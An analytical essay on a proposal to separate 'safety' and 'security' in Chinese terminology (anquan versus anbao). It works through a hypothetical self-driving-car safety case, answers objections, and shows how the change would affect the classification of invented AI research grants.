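Some newer research fields are hard to name in Chinese. "Security-informed safety" studies how attacks can undermine a system's safety. Because anquan means both safety and security, the name becomes 安全知悉的安全, roughly "anquan-informed anquan". Zhao's version, 安保知情安全, keeps the two ideas apart. Chinese also lacks a general word for security alone. The fixed terms for information security and cybersecurity don't cover guards at a building, checks on suppliers or the protection of a model's weights (the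 numbers that a model learns in training), so a writer who needs one word for all of these has to use anquan.

Zhao considers several alternatives to anbao and rejects them:

- 安防 (*anfang*) makes people think of burglar alarms, video surveillance and door controls, which is too narrow for cryptography or access to data.
- 保密性 (*baomixing*) means only confidentiality, and leaves out accuracy and availability.
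- 安全防护 (*anquan fanghu*), "security protection", explains the idea but is too long to form compounds.

Anbao is already in use, for example in the name of a security liaison mechanism between the Chinese embassy in Peru, the Peruvian police and Chinese companies there. It combines easily with other words, as in 网络安保 for cybersecurity, and is similar enough to anquan for readers to understand it.

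Under the proposal, authors would keep the official names of laws, standards and institutions, but use anbao in their own analysis, with a note at first use such as "信息安全 (in this article, 信息安保)". The State Administration for Market Regulation's standard on generative AI would therefore keep 安全 in its title. Zhao also advises authors not to use anquan alone for security in titles, abstracts and keywords, which is the paper's most useful rule for someone searching grant records.

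### A forged software update

Zhao's main example is a safety argument for a self-driving car. A safety argument is a document in which engineers set out their claims about a system and the evidence for them. Reviewers look for "defeaters", facts that would make a claim false. The car's makers claim to have a remedy for every dangerous situation they have identified.

The car receives software updates over the air and checks a digital signature to confirm each update's source. An attacker bypasses the check and installs an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception system. For example, the car might then need more certainty before it treats a shape as a pedestrian. The makers' remedies assumed the original threshold, so the safety claim no longer holds even though no component has failed.

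If the review documents call both matters 安全问题 ("anquan problems"), Zhao expects that reviewers may ask only whether the makers analyzed enough dangerous situations, and not for a list of likely attackers, evidence that the signature check works, or controls on suppliers. Reviewers could still raise the defeater, but the wording makes this less likely.

The example is hypothetical, and the size of the effect is unknown. English speakers have separate words for safety and security but still need reminders to consider both. Zhao mentions guidance from Britain's National Protective Security Authority that a safety argument is incomplete if it ignores security. A separate word would help a reviewer write down the missing question, but the reviewer also needs a procedure that requires someone to ask it.

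### Three objections

Zhao considers the strongest objection to be that Chinese usage is already fixed. Anquan is in the names of laws, standards, university subjects and professional qualifications. Zhao replies that authors can begin with new papers, textbooks and glossaries. Zhao also argues that the existing names make change more urgent, because ambiguity spreads from them into checklists and database fields, where context can't resolve it. Zhao adds that people will stop using anbao if it doesn't help them.

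This reply works for academic writing, where authors can define their own terms, but less well for funding. Ministries take program names from laws and official subjects, which the two-track rule doesn't change, and an applicant who answers a call for anquan research has a good reason to repeat the word. Another difficulty is that the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law both use anquan for security, the meaning Zhao wants to remove from the word. Authors would have to explain the exception whenever they cited either law.

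The next objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao answers that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing, and that the public connotations of *anbao* remind readers that security protects "assets, organizations, missions and social order". The first answer is convincing, since people get used to words. But Zhao rejects *anfang* for its association with alarms and cameras, and *anbao* has a similar association with guarding people and buildings, as the Peruvian example shows. "Social order" also adds a political purpose missing from the more technical definition in Zhao's glossary.

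Finally, critics might say that safety and security are too intertwined to separate. Zhao compares them to causes, symptoms and treatments in medicine, which affect one another but still need different names. Nikita Johnson and Tim Kelly, whom Zhao cites, keep safety and security reviews independent and have the teams exchange information at set points. This is Zhao's best reply to critics, because engineers can't describe how an attack causes an accident without a way to refer to each. Separate terms would also help with classifying grants, because a project such as MOST's on intelligent driving could have both words in its title, and an analyst would know to give it two labels.

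Zhao expects it will take researchers years of use to judge whether anbao is natural and stable enough. Until then, a paper with anquan in its title could be by someone who follows the proposal and means safety, or by someone who has never heard of it.

### Both remedies on a grant record

The next table applies both remedies to the invented project titles that illustrated the four purposes at the beginning. It uses the classes from version 1.0, which has the simpler scheme.

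| Purpose | Project title | TC260's class | Word under Zhao's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident prevention | "Why autonomous AI agents disregard a stop command" | Application | Anquan |
| System protection | "Defenses against poisoned training data in large language models" | Inherent | Anbao |
| Content control | "Automatic screening of chatbot answers on modern Chinese history" | Application | Anquan or anbao |
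| State protection | "Early warning of foreign supply cut-offs in AI chips" | Inherent | Probably anbao |

TC260 puts the stop command in the same class as the history filter, and poisoned data in the same class as chip supplies. Zhao's terms don't separate poisoned data from chip supplies either, so an outsider who knew both the class and the term still couldn't tell system protection from state protection. They also couldn't tell accident prevention from content control if the history project's author wrote "anquan".

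The proposal does not make clear whether content control is anquan or anbao. An unwelcome answer is an effect of the system on the outside world, which suggests anquan, but an official who believes that the answer threatens social order could call the filter anbao.

State protection is hard to classify for another reason. Zhao lists supply chains among the concerns of security, so a study of foreign chip restrictions would probably be called anbao, like ordinary cybersecurity. But "national security" has an official Chinese name, 国家安全, and the two-track rule keeps that name. The same study's title could therefore use either word, depending on whether the applicant mentioned national security (anquan) or the supply chain (anbao).

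In a hypothetical set of 100 grants with anquan in their titles, 20 are for accident prevention, 45 for system protection, 25 for content control and 10 for state protection. This example shows how much the proposal could help.

| Who changes to anbao | Grants still labeled anquan | Share for accident prevention |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 20% |
| A third of system protection projects | 85 | 24% |
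| All system protection projects | 55 | 36% |
| All system protection and state protection projects | 45 | 44% |

Even in the last row, more than half of the grants labeled anquan are for content control. The 30 accident prevention grants without the word in their titles are still missing, since a new word for security doesn't help identify them. At the invented grant sizes from the same example, the last row leaves 35 million yuan under anquan, including 10 million for accident prevention. The anbao grants total 140 million yuan, including 50 million for state protection.

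Changing the word would also make it harder to compare counts over time. If all system protection projects adopted anbao in one year, the number of grants labeled anquan would fall by 45 percent, even though the researchers were doing the same work. Analysts would have to search for both words and keep the two totals separate.

TC260's list is more useful if a database records the individual risk instead of the class. Interrupted chip supplies and poisoned data are both classed as "inherent", for example, but are separate entries. Of the 26 risks in version 1.0, 14 fit clearly into the table of purposes, including AI becoming uncontrollable and interrupted chip supplies. The placement of another seven is doubtful, and five fit two purposes. Those five include harmful content and cognitive warfare, so an analyst would have to read the project description of a grant on either one to tell content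 control from state protection.
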